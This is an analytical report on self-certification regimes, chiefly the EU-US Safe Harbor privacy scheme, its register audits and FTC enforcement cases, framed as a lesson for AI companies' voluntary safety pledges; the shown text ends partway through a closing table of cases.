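# Self-certification regimes: their enforcement record and what it implies for AI company pledges

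## How self-certification works and how to judge its record

Under self-certification, a company formally declares that it meets a standard, and the authorities accept the declaration without requiring outside proof first. The company then gains benefits such as access to a market or the right to receive personal data from abroad, until the declaration is shown to be false. Governments use self-certification for many household goods, for cars in the United States and for transfers of personal data, largely because it is quick and cheap. Companies that train the most capable AI models have adopted something close to it. They publish safety frameworks stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

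Standards specialists call self-certification a "supplier's declaration of conformity". *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses this term when a supplier vouches for its own product based on tests, inspections or audits that it ran or paid for. It reserves "certification" for a statement by somebody independent of both maker and user. By that definition "self-certification" is a contradiction in terms, but the drafters of the privacy schemes chose the word and people still use it.

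Four other arrangements sit close to it.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether the standard is met | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | An official, before the activity starts | A state examiner tests a learner before she may drive alone |
| Third-party certification | An outside body, often one that the company pays | A laboratory tests a kettle and lets the maker print the laboratory's safety mark on it |
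| Delegation | Employees of the company, acting for the authority | A bus company's own examiner, with the state's authorization, gives new drivers their driving test |
| Self-certification | The company, in a formal declaration | A kettle maker runs its own tests and signs a declaration that the kettle meets the safety rules |
| Voluntary commitment | Nobody in particular | A supermarket promises to halve its plastic packaging by 2030 |

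The boundaries between these categories are less clear than they look in a table. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a third party as a body outside the control or influence of buyer and seller, but NIST staff point out in a slide presentation that such bodies do have a financial interest in the assessment itself. Self-certification differs from a voluntary commitment mostly in the outside rules and consequences attached to it. A supermarket making a voluntary commitment picks its own target and can quietly drop it, while a kettle maker that self-certifies declares that its product meets rules somebody else wrote, under a scheme with consequences for a wrong declaration.

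Carnahan and Phelps write that a declaration generally suits cases where a failure would do little harm, where suitable penalties exist, or where the authorities can remove bad products from the market. In a companion guide, *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (2018), they suggest that an agency weigh the risk and consequences of failure against the cost of proof. They also suggest asking, among other things, whether the industry has a documented history of compliance and whether the penalties deter violations. They stress that the decision requires judgment and can't be reduced to a formula.

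### The parts of a working scheme

A self-certification scheme needs a precise standard, a declaration, a register, renewal, checking and a sanction. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework Principles*, the rules under which American companies can now receive personal data from the European Union, are a convenient example because they include all six.

A standard is precise if an outsider could use it to show that a declaration is false. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a water pipe that must withstand a stated pressure under a stated test. Some of the privacy rules come close to that. For example, a company's privacy notice must link to the official list of participants, and anyone can check whether it does. Other rules are too vague, such as the requirement to take "reasonable and appropriate measures" to secure data, because two competent auditors could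 disagree about whether a company has met it. A standard must also cover what matters. In another of the primer's examples, a standard covers the cord of a coffee pot but not the heating element, so a maker can truthfully declare that it complies while telling the buyer little about whether the pot is safe.

When a company declares that it meets a standard, a regulator can hold it to that statement. Joining the privacy framework is voluntary, but once a company has declared its adherence, "effective compliance is compulsory", as the Department puts it. Without a declaration, the regulator would need another law that imposes the same standard, and often no such law exists.

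The register is the Department's official public list of companies whose certification is current. The Department also keeps a record of companies it has removed, with a warning that they may no longer claim to take part. Customers can check a company's claim to be certified against the register instead of having to ask the company.

Companies in the privacy framework must re-certify every year, and the Department removes those that do not. Without renewal, the register would gradually fill with companies that had made a promise once but had since merged, changed their business or lost the only employee who understood it. A company that leaves must either keep applying the principles to the data it already holds and confirm this annually, protect the data by another authorized means, or return or delete it.

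Checking is the expensive part of self-certification. The framework calls for follow-up procedures to verify that what companies say about their privacy practices is true. Under Safe Harbor, the first of the transatlantic privacy schemes, a company could do this verification itself, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2013), a Washington think tank with corporate privacy officers on its advisory board. A company's check of its own declaration adds little that an outsider can rely on. The rules for certain radio transmitters are stricter. Certifying bodies must obtain samples from suppliers or the marketplace, test them and report to the Federal Communications Commission each year. Where nobody checks, false claims come to light only through complaints, accidents or leaks.

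The last element of self-certification is the sanction. The Department can remove a persistent offender from the list, and the company must then return or delete the data it received. Enforcement agencies can also bring cases. Without a sanction, a company caught making a false claim would only have to edit a web page.

### Deception under Section 5

For most American companies in the privacy schemes, the legal sanction is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The policy statement that the agency still uses, FTC (1983), defines deception as a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and that is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do.

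The FTC can meet this test without finding anyone who was actually deceived. It also doesn't have to prove intent, so a company that forgot to renew its certification can be liable along with one that lied. The agency presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. If a statement has two reasonable readings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The FTC reads a claim as a reasonable member of its target audience would, such as a reasonable doctor if the claim is aimed at doctors.

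A voluntary promise becomes enforceable when a company publishes it to customers. The promise is then a representation, which may be deceptive if the company acts differently; the FTC lists failure to perform promised services among its examples of deception. Because the offense is the mismatch between promise and conduct, a company can reduce its exposure by promising less or by promising vaguely. The FTC generally does not pursue exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, or honestly held opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. A company is therefore fairly safe printing "We care deeply about your privacy", whereas "We are certified under the framework" is a factual claim that can be wrong. A pledge addressed only to a government is a harder case, because the FTC would have to connect it to some consumer's choice.

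Penalties come late in the FTC's enforcement process. When the agency has reason to believe that a company has broken the law, it can issue a complaint, and the company may settle by signing a consent agreement. The company admits no liability, accepts an order and gives up judicial review. The agency then normally takes public comments for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final (FTC 2025). The resulting consent order binds the company to stated conduct, and in a false-claim case the requirements are modest. The National Law Review reported that the order against NTT, a data-center operator, barred it from misrepresenting its participation in privacy programs and required it to protect, return or delete the data it had collected as a member.

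The FTC normally cannot obtain civil penalties for a first breach of Section 5, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744* explains, but it can for breach of an order. The current maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the online federal rulebook. The maximum normally rises each January, but *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026) told agencies to keep the 2025 levels because a government shutdown had left no October price data for the formula. Each day of a continuing failure to obey an order counts as a separate violation, Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* notes, so a year of defiance could in principle cost about $19.4 million, though a federal court sets the actual sum.

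The FTC can also seek a penalty in limited circumstances. The company must have knowingly broken a formal trade rule, or knowingly done what the agency has already found deceptive in a litigated case against someone else. Settlements don't count as such findings, no matter how many the FTC has reached.

### Two kinds of failure

A company can fail a self-certification scheme through a false claim of participation or a substantive violation. It makes a false claim if it says it is a member but never joined or its certification has lapsed. It commits a substantive violation if it breaks the scheme's rules, for example by passing personal data to a business partner without the required contract.

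A false claim is far easier to detect than a substantive violation. An official can catch one in a few minutes by checking the company's privacy policy against the register, both of which are public, and the company need not know. A substantive violation happens inside the company, in its databases, contracts and staff habits. To find it, the FTC may have to issue a civil investigative demand, which compels documents, written answers or testimony. The company can petition to limit or quash the demand, and if it still refuses to comply, the agency has to go to court.

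A lapsed certification is only weak evidence that a company has broken the underlying privacy principles. When twelve companies settled charges in 2014 that they had claimed Safe Harbor certifications that had lapsed, the FTC added that this alone did not necessarily show a breach of the principles, according to Winston & Strawn's *Twelve Companies Falsely Claiming to Comply with International Safe Harbor Privacy Framework* (2014). A company that lets its certification lapse may also be neglecting its privacy practices, but that has to be shown case by case. For example, the FTC charged EmpiriStat, a Maryland firm that supports clinical trials, with advertising a certification that had lapsed in 2018 and also with failing to verify that its published privacy policy was accurate and fully in practice.

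### What a count of cases can and cannot tell

Enforcement cases are the most visible part of any scheme's record, and it is tempting to treat them as a measure of compliance. They are the product of several quantities, most of them unknown:

cases = companies × share in breach × chance of discovery × chance that the regulator then brings a case

By late 2013, more than 4,000 companies had joined Safe Harbor and the FTC had brought ten actions. The European Commission questioned whether this was sufficient enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that European authorities had referred few complaints, and concluded from the same ten actions that enforcement was effective and the Europeans had been reluctant to act. The number of actions can't settle the dispute, because it depends on both how many companies were in breach and what share of them the FTC found. Assuming every discovery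 led to a case, there would be ten cases if 1% of 4,000 companies were in breach and the FTC found a quarter of them, or if half were in breach and it found one in 200. The count also doesn't show how hard the FTC looked, because its investigations are generally non-public before a complaint, and those that end without one may leave no public trace.

### When a false claim pays

The economics of deterrence fit in one line. For a company that simply calculates, a false claim pays when

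benefit > chance of detection × cost if detected

with the benefit and the chance taken over the same period. Take an invented company that earns an extra $30,000 a year by claiming a certification it lacks. The chance that anyone notices within the year is 2%, and being caught would cost it $200,000 in fines, legal fees and lost customers. The expected cost is $4,000, so the claim pays handsomely. To reverse the sum, the authorities would have to raise the chance of detection above 15%, or the cost above $1.5 million.

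Section 5 usually allows no fine for a first violation. If the company's only losses were legal fees and reputational damage totaling $50,000, the chance of detection would have to exceed 60% to deter a violation. That is conceivable for false claims of participation, since a regulator could compare every privacy policy with the register, but very hard to imagine for substantive violations.

Reputation may matter more than these figures suggest. Executives told the Future of Privacy Forum that FTC enforcement and damage to their company's reputation were significant reasons for complying, although they spoke for companies already in the scheme and had little reason to say otherwise. The condition also assumes that firms calculate whether complying is worthwhile. A firm that missed its renewal date through carelessness made no such calculation, and an email reminder might do more than a larger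 fine to get it to renew on time.

### How targeted samples mislead

Auditors look for failures and report what share of their sample failed, which seems to avoid the problem with case counts, but what that share means depends on how they chose the sample. Carnahan and Phelps write that inspection results generally apply only to the items inspected or the lot they came from, and inspectors with small budgets sensibly go where they expect trouble.

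Suppose 1,000 products are on sale and 50 of them, or 5%, break the rules. Inspectors use complaints and suspiciously low prices to choose 100 products, and find that 30 break the rules. They have chosen well, because a random sample of 100 would include about five such products. But the 30% failure rate is six times the true market rate because the inspectors chose products that looked suspicious, so a newspaper would be wrong to report it as the rate for the whole market.

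A targeted sample still gives a minimum. If the tests were sound, at least 30 of the 1,000 products are bad, so the true rate is at least 3%. Estimating the true rate requires a random sample or a check of every participant. Even then, the result covers only what the auditors tested. For example, a complete comparison of privacy policies with a register would give the exact rate of false membership claims on that day, but it would not measure how often companies misuse data.

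## What audits of the Safe Harbor register found, 2002 to 2013

Safe Harbor ran from 2000 until the EU's highest court struck it down in 2015, and it relied almost entirely on companies' own declarations. Outsiders checked the register and the companies' privacy policies several times between 2002 and 2013.

### How the scheme worked

A 1995 EU law let personal data leave the EU only for countries with an "adequate" level of protection. The United States had privacy laws for particular sectors but no general one, so the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 26 July 2000 pursuant to Directive 95/46/EC* (2000) applied the test to companies instead of the country. An American company that promised to follow seven privacy principles was treated as providing adequate protection and could receive European data.

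The principles required a company to tell people why it collected their data (notice), to let them opt out of having it disclosed to third parties or put to new uses (choice), and to pass it only to recipients who would protect it (onward transfer). The company also had to secure the data, keep it relevant and accurate, and let people see and correct it. The seventh principle, enforcement, called for an independent body to hear complaints, a way to verify the company's claims, and consequences for breaking the rules.

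To join Safe Harbor, a company sent the Commerce Department a letter signed by a corporate officer. The letter described what the company did with European data, where the public could read its privacy policy, and who would hear complaints. The legal benefits began on the date of notification, before anyone had checked the company's claims. As under today's framework, the company had to renew every year or lose its place on the register. If it left, it still had to apply the principles to the data it had already received. A company that verified its own compliance instead of hiring an outside reviewer had an officer sign a yearly statement, which outsiders could see on request.

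Before the scheme started, the Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, noted its weak point, which was that the US Department of Commerce would not check in advance whether a company qualified. The European Parliament also asked for improvements in July 2000, but the Commission approved the scheme three weeks later.

Staff at the US Department of Commerce checked companies' paperwork for the required elements and asked for corrections where something was missing. Academics who studied the scheme for the Commission in 2004 reported that a review took one business day, according to *Commerce and International Privacy Activities*, a critical account by the World Privacy Forum, a US advocacy group. A disclaimer on the Department's website stated that it "does not assess" the adequacy of any company's privacy policy or the company's adherence to it. But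 a 2009 Department guide told companies that self-certifying would assure European organizations that they provided "adequate" protection. A European business that read the guide and missed the disclaimer could easily have thought that somebody had checked the companies' privacy protections.

### The reviews of 2002 and 2004

The Commission's first review drew on a 2001 study by Joel Reidenberg, a law professor at Fordham University. The World Privacy Forum quotes Reidenberg as finding shortcomings with "virtually every single adherent" and an "abysmal level of implementation". Policies were hard to find, contradictory or missing. In milder language, the Commission wrote in its February 2002 paper that a substantial number of companies were not as transparent as it expected. Safe Harbor had only 88 companies in August 2001, by the Future of Privacy Forum's count, and early difficulties could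 explain the findings.

For the second review, the European Commission's *The implementation of Commission Decision 520/2000/EC* (2004), researchers read the privacy policies of a random 10% of the 401 companies then on the register, so the results should hold for the whole register. The Commission didn't publish percentages. It reported that a "substantial minority" of companies had no visible privacy policy and that "relatively few" had one that reflected all seven principles. Percentages from a sample of about 40 would have been rough anyway, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way on a finding of 50%.

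Some of the failures seemed to come from confusion. Nearly three quarters of the companies had chosen a panel of European data protection authorities to hear complaints, and the rules required them to promise to follow its advice. Almost none of those in the sample had published such a promise. But the Department's online form had no box for it, so companies may not have known that one was needed. The study also suggested that bad faith was not necessarily the cause.

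They warned, however, that the scheme's reliance on Section 5 might encourage vague policies. In the extreme case the Commission described, a company that published no commitment at all was breaking the Safe Harbor rules, but the FTC had no authority to enforce the principles against it because it had not publicly committed to them.

Neither review looked at what companies did with data. The Commission said in 2004 that it had audited no companies because audits were expensive and it had no power to force American companies to submit to them.

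### Connolly's check of the whole register in 2008

For *The US Safe Harbor* (2008), Chris Connolly, a director of the Australian consultancy Galexia, downloaded the register on October 17, 2008 and tested every entry against a few requirements, most of them drawn from the enforcement principle. The table shows the results, with each company removed at the first test it failed.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
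|---|---|---|
| (All entries on the register) | | 1,597 |
| Duplicate, test file, or company that collected no EU data | 26 | 1,571 |
| Department marked it "not current" | 329 | 1,242 |
| Renewal date had passed, though the Department still showed it as current | 133 | 1,109 |
| Nobody could reach the privacy policy | 57 | 1,052 |
| Policy did not mention Safe Harbor | 127 | 925 |
| Policy gave no information on who hears complaints | 279 | 646 |
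| Complaints went to an arbitrator that Connolly judged unaffordable | 107 | 539 |
| Company relied on a complaints or privacy program that had closed or did not list it | 34 | 505 |
| Policy available only with a password or on request | 151 | 354 |
| Unauthorized seal, or claim of official certification | 6 | 348 |

Only 1,109 of the 1,597 entries were current members, when the Department was announcing "nearly 1,700" certified organizations. The 133 companies with expired renewal dates were a particular problem for the scheme, because the register showed them as current to any European business that consulted it. Connolly tried allowing a six-week grace period for late renewals, but this changed the status of only 18 companies.

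Of the 1,109 current members, 348, or 31%, passed every test. Two of the tests are disputable. The rules required complaints procedures to be "affordable" without naming a price, and some companies that kept their policy behind a password may have been certifying only their employees' records. Without these two tests, at most 606 companies pass, so at least 45% of current members still fail on matters that anyone with a web browser could check. Connolly did not check the scheme's other six principles and thought it unlikely that many of the 348 would satisfy them.

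Only 54 of the 348 had extended their certification to all categories of data. The rules allowed a company to leave out some data, such as employee records and paper files, so this last figure measures how much the scheme covered, not how many of the 1,597 companies followed its rules. It matters mostly to a customer who sees the words "Safe Harbor" and assumes they cover all data.

Across the full register, including lapsed entries, 175 companies had no working privacy policy and another 246 released theirs only to people who had a password or asked to see the policy. Some published policies were one or two sentences long. The shortest read, in full, "Company X maintains privacy measures that exceed Safe Harbor requirements" (Connolly removed the company's name).

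Connolly found that 209 companies had chosen one of two commercial arbitration services to hear complaints. One of them, the American Arbitration Association, charged $120 to $1,200 an hour with a four-hour minimum, plus a $950 administration fee, so a case there cost at least $1,430. Some companies expected the consumer to share the bill. Hardly any consumers would pay such fees over a minor complaint, such as a retailer passing on their email address.

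The Department had introduced an official mark for members, and half of the 26 companies displaying it failed Connolly's tests. Other companies had made their own seals with graphics software, often with the Department's logo. SurveyGizmo, an online survey firm that wasn't a member, offered its customers Safe Harbor badges to put in their surveys. Another 24 companies claimed that the Department or the EU had certified them, although neither had certified any company.

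### False claims doubled while their share fell

Connolly's most serious finding in 2008 was that 206 companies claimed on their websites to be Safe Harbor members when they weren't. More than half of the claims (112) were over a year out of date, and the oldest went back to June 2003. The evidence for this finding is good because Connolly kept date-stamped screenshots or files for all 206 companies.

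*EU/US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2013), testimony to a European Parliament committee, reported that the number of false claimants had risen to 331 in 2010 and 427 in September 2013, about double the 2008 figure. (The testimony gives 208 for 2008 instead of 206, a negligible difference.) The false claimants of 2013 included household names with hundreds of millions of customers.

But the register had nearly tripled, from 1,109 current members to 3,246. A fair rate compares false claims with all claims of membership, true and false:

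2008: 206 ÷ (1,109 + 206) = 15.7%

2013: 427 ÷ (3,246 + 427) = 11.6%

The share of false claims fell from about 16% to about 12%, assuming that every current member advertised its membership. The Department admitted in 2013 that up to 10% might not have done so, which would raise the second figure to about 13%.

Two other rates appeared that autumn. Connolly testified that one claim in seven was "a lie", while the European Commission's *On the Functioning of the Safe Harbour* (2013) put the share at about 10%. Both relied on the same 427 companies. Neither showed the arithmetic, but they probably divided by different totals.

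| Figure for 2013 | Probable calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Connolly's "one in seven" | 427 ÷ just under 3,000 members | a little over 14% |
| Share of all membership claims | 427 ÷ (3,246 + 427) | 11.6% |
| European Commission's "about 10%" | 427 ÷ all 4,181 entries, current or not | 10.2% |

Connolly cited "less than 3,000" participants in testimony, fewer than the Department counted. The Commission seems to have counted every lapsed company on the register, even those that had removed the claim of membership from their websites. The Commission described its figure as a share of companies claiming membership, so 12% fits its definition better.

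The fall from 16% to 12% probably reflects a smaller proportion of lapsed companies on the register (22% in 2013, down from 29% in 2008) rather than greater care about removing old claims. More than half the current members in 2013 had joined within about three years, so they had had few renewal dates to miss. In 2008 the register held 462 lapsed companies, and the 206 false claims equalled 45% of that number. In 2013 it held 935, and the 427 false claims equalled 46%. Connolly worked from the register, so nearly all the false claimants were probably lapsed members. If they were, a company that let its certification lapse was about as likely to leave the claim standing in 2013 as in 2008.

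These counts also presumably understate the number of false claims. A company that claimed membership but never joined doesn't appear on the register, so an auditor who starts from the register will find it only by luck.

### What the Commerce Department's own figures showed

The Commission's 2013 paper also published the Department's figures on its own reviews. They show how much the result of a document check depends on how thorough the check is.

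| | 2010 | 2013 (to mid-September) |
|---|---|---|
| First-time applications sent back for improvement | 93 of 512 (18%) | 340 of 602 (56%) |
| Renewals sent back for improvement | 231 of 1,417 (16%) | 493 of 1,809 (27%) |
| First-time applicants never listed | 33 of 513 (6%) | 75 of 605 (12%) |

The threefold rise probably reflects closer review by the Department, which the Commission had been pressing for, more than greater carelessness among applicants. Part of it comes from new requirements introduced in March 2013, such as a link from each privacy policy to the register. Still, the figures suggest that in earlier years the Department had approved many applications that it would later have returned. More than a quarter of the companies renewing in 2013 had to fix something, although each had passed a review before.

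Applicants faced a modest chance of rejection, but once a company was on the register, the Department rarely removed it for breaking the principles. By December 2011 it had removed 323 companies. Of these, 94 had gone out of business, 88 had merged or been bought, and 95 left at the request of a parent company. Another 41 had repeatedly failed to renew, and five left for miscellaneous reasons. As far as the European Commission could tell, none of the removals resulted from a compliance problem that the Department had found through its own checks.

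The extra effort improved public disclosure. Connolly, a critic of the scheme, reported that by 2013 more than 90% of members had a public privacy policy and more than 80% gave basic information about Safe Harbor or linked to its website. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Peter Hustinx, told the same parliamentary inquiry that most issues had been settled. But over 30% of members still did not tell consumers who would hear their complaints, compared with 37% of all entries on the register in 2008.

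The Department was also slow to adopt a simple remedy for lapses. In November 2013, thirteen years into the scheme, it told the Commission that it would begin contacting members a month before their renewal date to warn them to remove their Safe Harbor claims if they chose not to renew.

### Why so few people complained

The designers of Safe Harbor expected enforcement to rely heavily on complaints, but hardly any came. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that the FTC received no referrals from EU member states before January 2010 and four in the following four years. The panel of European data protection authorities had received four complaints by 2013. Private complaints bodies received more requests, but the Department told the Commission that the vast majority came from people with problems such as a forgotten password. In 2012 the Better Business Bureau's program, one of the most widely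 used, received 121 complaints, of which eight fell within its remit. JAMS, the other commercial arbitration service that Connolly had criticized, had never had a Safe Harbor case.

In 2004 the European Commission thought that the absence of complaints "may give some indication of compliance", but in 2013 it wrote that such an absence did not allow conclusions about how the scheme was working.

The later view is sounder. To complain about a substantive violation, a European would first have to learn that an American company had sold her address or kept it too long, which companies don't usually disclose. She would then have to know that Safe Harbor existed and find out who heard complaints, information missing from almost a third of privacy policies. Even after the Department persuaded the American Arbitration Association to cut its charge to a flat $200, about a fifth of members used a service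 that charged the complainant. The European panel was free, but the Future of Privacy Forum noted that it had no public-facing website. The think tank also checked the websites of eight national authorities and found that several offered very little about Safe Harbor.

Connolly testified that consumers and privacy advocates had complained about false claims for years without success, and that giving the American authorities lists of the companies had made little difference. The FTC had brought a handful of cases over lapsed certifications in 2009. European regulators could suspend data flows to a company that was probably breaking the principles, but the Commission knew of no case in which one had done so. German authorities instead told exporters in April 2010 to check for themselves that the American recipient's certification was still valid.

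### The defense of the scheme

The Future of Privacy Forum replied two weeks after the Commission published its criticism. Its own count of false claims largely confirmed Connolly's. Of about 975 lapsed companies on the register, 446 still referred to Safe Harbor in their privacy policies, though the two sides disagreed about what this meant.

The think tank argued first that many of these references were harmless. By its reading, only 294 of the companies clearly claimed to be active members, while the other 152 only committed themselves to the principles, which anyone may do. Of the 294, 114 had lapsed within the past year and might have been renewing, which left 180 "serious" violators. This correction is useful because Connolly's total includes both companies that forgot to pay a fee last month and companies that have advertised an expired certification for five years. Still, 180 companies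 is about 5% of all membership claims.

The think tank's main argument, which the FTC would also make in 2014, was that a lapse alone does not show a breach of the principles. A company may have missed a payment, merged, or switched to another lawful way of moving data, and may be treating the data exactly as before. The FTC could still pursue it for breaking any promise left on its website. The think tank concluded that it was premature to call Safe Harbor ineffective without evidence that lapsed companies were transferring data without proper protection.

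Defenders of the scheme are right that a lapsed certification doesn't show that a company mishandles data. But the difference between a lapsed certification and a current one may be one letter and a fee, so a current one doesn't show good handling either. Even if it handles data well, a company whose certification lapses loses its assured status as an adequate recipient, so a European business that relies on the old claim and keeps sending it data may be breaking EU law without knowing it.

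The think tank's positive evidence came from interviews with staff at three members. Intel had reworked its supplier contracts to meet the onward transfer principle, and its senior lawyers and privacy chief met each year before it renewed its certification. Procter & Gamble's annual review took several months and ended with a signature from the head of internal audit. Ancestry.com, the family history site, compared its practices with the principles, closed the gaps and built a more thorough system for auditing itself. There is no particular reason to doubt these accounts, and they show that self-certification can lead a company to do real work. However, they come from the people responsible for that work, at well-known companies with legal departments. About 60% of Safe Harbor's members had 250 employees or fewer, and nobody reported on how those members prepared their letters.

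Reidenberg, the Commission's researchers and Connolly read websites, the Department read applications, and the Future of Privacy Forum read websites and talked to executives. None of them examined how a member stored, used or passed on European data. The closest evidence in the Forum's report comes from 15 audits that the French regulator carried out in 2011 on multinationals with permission to send data abroad. The regulator found no major problems, but it was checking compliance with its own authorizations, not with Safe Harbor.

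The rules of 2000 mention better methods for companies that chose an outside review, including auditing, random reviews and "decoys" (such as planted records that reveal where data ends up), but never required anyone to use them. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that the American authorities investigate a certain percentage of companies after each certification or renewal, checking whether they complied in practice and not only whether they met the formal requirements. It also recommended a follow-up investigation, one year later, of any company found in breach.

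## FTC cases over false Safe Harbor claims and against the TRUSTe seal

Safe Harbor opened in November 2000, and for almost nine years the Federal Trade Commission brought no case under it. It then brought 39 before the EU's highest court ended the scheme in October 2015. In 36 of those cases the FTC alleged that a company had falsely claimed to participate, and in only three that a company had broken the privacy principles.

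### The first cases, in 2009

The first company charged was Balls of Kryptonite, an online shop in Pasadena, California, according to Galexia's *US Prosecution for false web claim of Safe Harbor status* (2009). Its only officer, Jaivin Karnani, sold cameras and game consoles to British customers through websites ending in ".co.uk" that listed prices in pounds and mentioned the Royal Mail. Customers who thought they were buying from a British shop faced unexpected import duties and invalid warranties, and some faced a 50% fee for returns.

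The fourth of five counts in the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2009) concerned Safe Harbor. The company had sometimes advertised that it had self-certified to the Commerce Department, but it never had. The 2011 settlement order imposed a $500,000 judgment but suspended it because, according to the FTC, the defendants could not pay. The FTC would probably have sued over the cameras even without the false Safe Harbor claim, so the case is weak evidence that the agency had started to police Safe Harbor.

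In October 2009, the FTC announced settlements with six small companies solely over Safe Harbor claims: World Innovators, ExpatEdge Partners, Onyx Graphics, Directors Desk, Collectify and Progressive Gaitways. All six had joined the scheme, let their certifications lapse and kept claiming to be current. According to the FTC's complaint, World Innovators' certification was out of date from September 2004 to July 2009 (FTC, 2009). Chris Connolly, whose 2008 audit had found 206 false claims, later said his research had led in part to these cases.

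### One case from complaint to order

Directors Desk ran a website where company directors could read board papers and minutes. The FTC's *In the Matter of Directors Desk LLC* (2010) is three pages long.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2007 | Directors Desk self-certifies |
| February 2008 | It does not renew, and the Commerce Department marks it "not current" |
| December 2008 | Its privacy policy still claims membership |
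| August 2009 | It renews |
| October 2009 | The FTC announces a proposed settlement and invites comments |
| January 2010 | The FTC issues the complaint and makes the order final |

Directors Desk's privacy policy stated that "Directors Desk is a participant in the Safe Harbor program". It also invited readers to view the certification on the Commerce Department's website, which listed it as "not current". The FTC charged that the company had falsely represented itself as a current participant from February 2008 to August 2009, a deceptive practice under Section 5. The FTC did not have to examine how Directors Desk handled European records to bring this charge. Its three exhibits were the original certification, a declaration about the company's status on the register, and a copy of the privacy policy.

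The FTC's *Directors Desk LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Orders To Aid Public Comment* (2009) sets out the terms of the company's proposed consent order. Directors Desk may not misrepresent its membership in any privacy, security or other compliance program sponsored by a government or other third party. It must keep compliance records for five years, give the order to the staff it concerns, tell the FTC about changes in its corporate status, file an initial compliance report and make later reports available to the FTC. The order expires after twenty years, with certain exceptions. It requires no payment, and the company admitted no violation. These terms became the template for later orders, and Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog, described the same five-year and twenty-year periods in orders from April 2015.

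Directors Desk therefore faced only legal fees and some paperwork for eighteen months of false advertising. The order matters more for future violations, because each breach of it could bring a civil penalty of up to $16,000 (the maximum at the time), which the FTC could not have sought for the original claim.

Directors Desk renewed its Safe Harbor certification two months before the FTC announced the settlement, and World Innovators seems to have renewed in July. Presumably both had heard from the FTC by then. If so, an inquiry was enough to get the false claims corrected, and the FTC issued its orders afterward.

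### The dispute over Directors Desk's arbitrator

Connolly argued during the comment period that the FTC had charged Directors Desk with the wrong thing. The company did not tell customers who would hear their complaints. Complaints went to the American Arbitration Association, where just filing one cost about $4,000, according to Galexia's *FTC enforcement against false Safe Harbor claims* (2010). Connolly thought that the omission and the fee both broke the enforcement principle, and that by settling only the membership claim the FTC might appear to endorse the company's privacy protection.

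In a brief reply, FTC (2010), the agency said it had reviewed Connolly's two allegations and found no violation. It said it had no evidence that the company's practices fell short, and that no European authority had ever referred a case to it. The agency did not explain why a hidden arbitrator with a $4,000 fee satisfied the rules.

The FTC had some excuse for saying nothing about the fee, since the rules called for "affordable" procedures without naming a price. Its silence about the arbitrator is harder to defend, though a later case suggests a possible reason. In April 2015 the FTC charged TES Franchising with deceiving consumers about how it settled disputes. The company's website sent them to an arbitrator in Connecticut and split the cost, but its certification filing had promised to use the European data protection authorities, which, the FTC noted, charge consumers nothing and require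 no hearing in person. TES's published terms contradicted its filing, which is a straightforward deception, whereas Directors Desk had published nothing about its arbitrator. A material omission can also be deceptive, but that is harder to prove than a contradiction between two documents. The European Commission had warned in 2004 that relying on Section 5 might reward companies for publishing less, and these two cases are consistent with that warning.

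The FTC rightly pointed out in its reply that if Directors Desk claimed to follow Safe Harbor while breaking the principles, it could now be in breach of its order and liable for penalties. But this applied only to the few companies that the FTC had already caught and placed under orders, and someone would still have to discover the violation.

Connolly welcomed the six cases as "a good warning shot" but never accepted the outcome of this one, telling the European Parliament in 2013 that it was "probably the low-point in the history of Safe Harbor oversight".

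### Google, Facebook and Myspace

The only three cases about the principles themselves involved Google (2011), Facebook (2011) and Myspace (2012), and in each of them Safe Harbor was one count among several. Google's case arose from the launch of its social network, Buzz. Ramirez (2017), then the FTC's chairwoman, explained in a letter to the Swiss government that whenever the agency investigated a company over privacy, it checked whether the company also made Safe Harbor claims and added any apparent breaches of the principles to the charges. This method takes little extra work, but it can only catch companies already under investigation for some other reason.

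These orders required much more than the one against Directors Desk. Each company must run a comprehensive privacy program for twenty years that identifies foreseeable risks and has controls to address them. Independent assessors must examine the program regularly, and the FTC receives their reports.

In 2012 Google paid a civil penalty of $22.5 million, a record at the time, to settle allegations that it had violated its 2011 FTC order. This was not a Safe Harbor fine, and the FTC could not have sought it without that order. At $16,000 per violation, the penalty equals about 1,400 violations, which is few for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

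### The cases of 2014 and 2015

On January 21, 2014, the FTC announced settlements with twelve companies whose certifications had expired (Hunton Andrews Kurth, *FTC Announces Settlement with Twelve Companies Falsely Claiming Compliance*, 2014). Less than two months earlier, the European Commission had urged the agency to step up its enforcement (Hogan Lovells, *FTC Settles Actions Against Twelve Companies for Improperly Representing Safe Harbor Certification*). Investigations and settlements usually take longer than that, so the FTC had probably started before the Commission published its criticism. Still, the agency was under pressure. It had also promised to investigate a list of companies that Galexia had accused, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2014).

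The twelve companies were better known than the six from 2009. They included the internet provider Level 3, the file-sharing company BitTorrent and three National Football League teams. Two more companies settled in February and May, and the agency made all fourteen orders final in June (FTC, 2014).

In April 2015 the FTC announced settlements with TES Franchising and American International Mailing, whose certifications had lapsed years before. TES had also falsely claimed to hold a license from TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals.

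The FTC brought cases against thirteen more companies in August 2015. Seven had let their certifications lapse, and the FTC alleged that the other six, including a bagel maker and a medical waste firm, had never applied. Connolly's counts probably missed nearly all companies that never applied, because he started from the register. Six cases out of thirteen suggests that such false claims were not rare, but the FTC chose which cases to bring, so we can't use them to estimate how common the claims were.

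| Announced | Companies | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | 1 (Karnani's shop) | Claimed a certification it never had |
| October 2009 | 6 | Lapsed certification |
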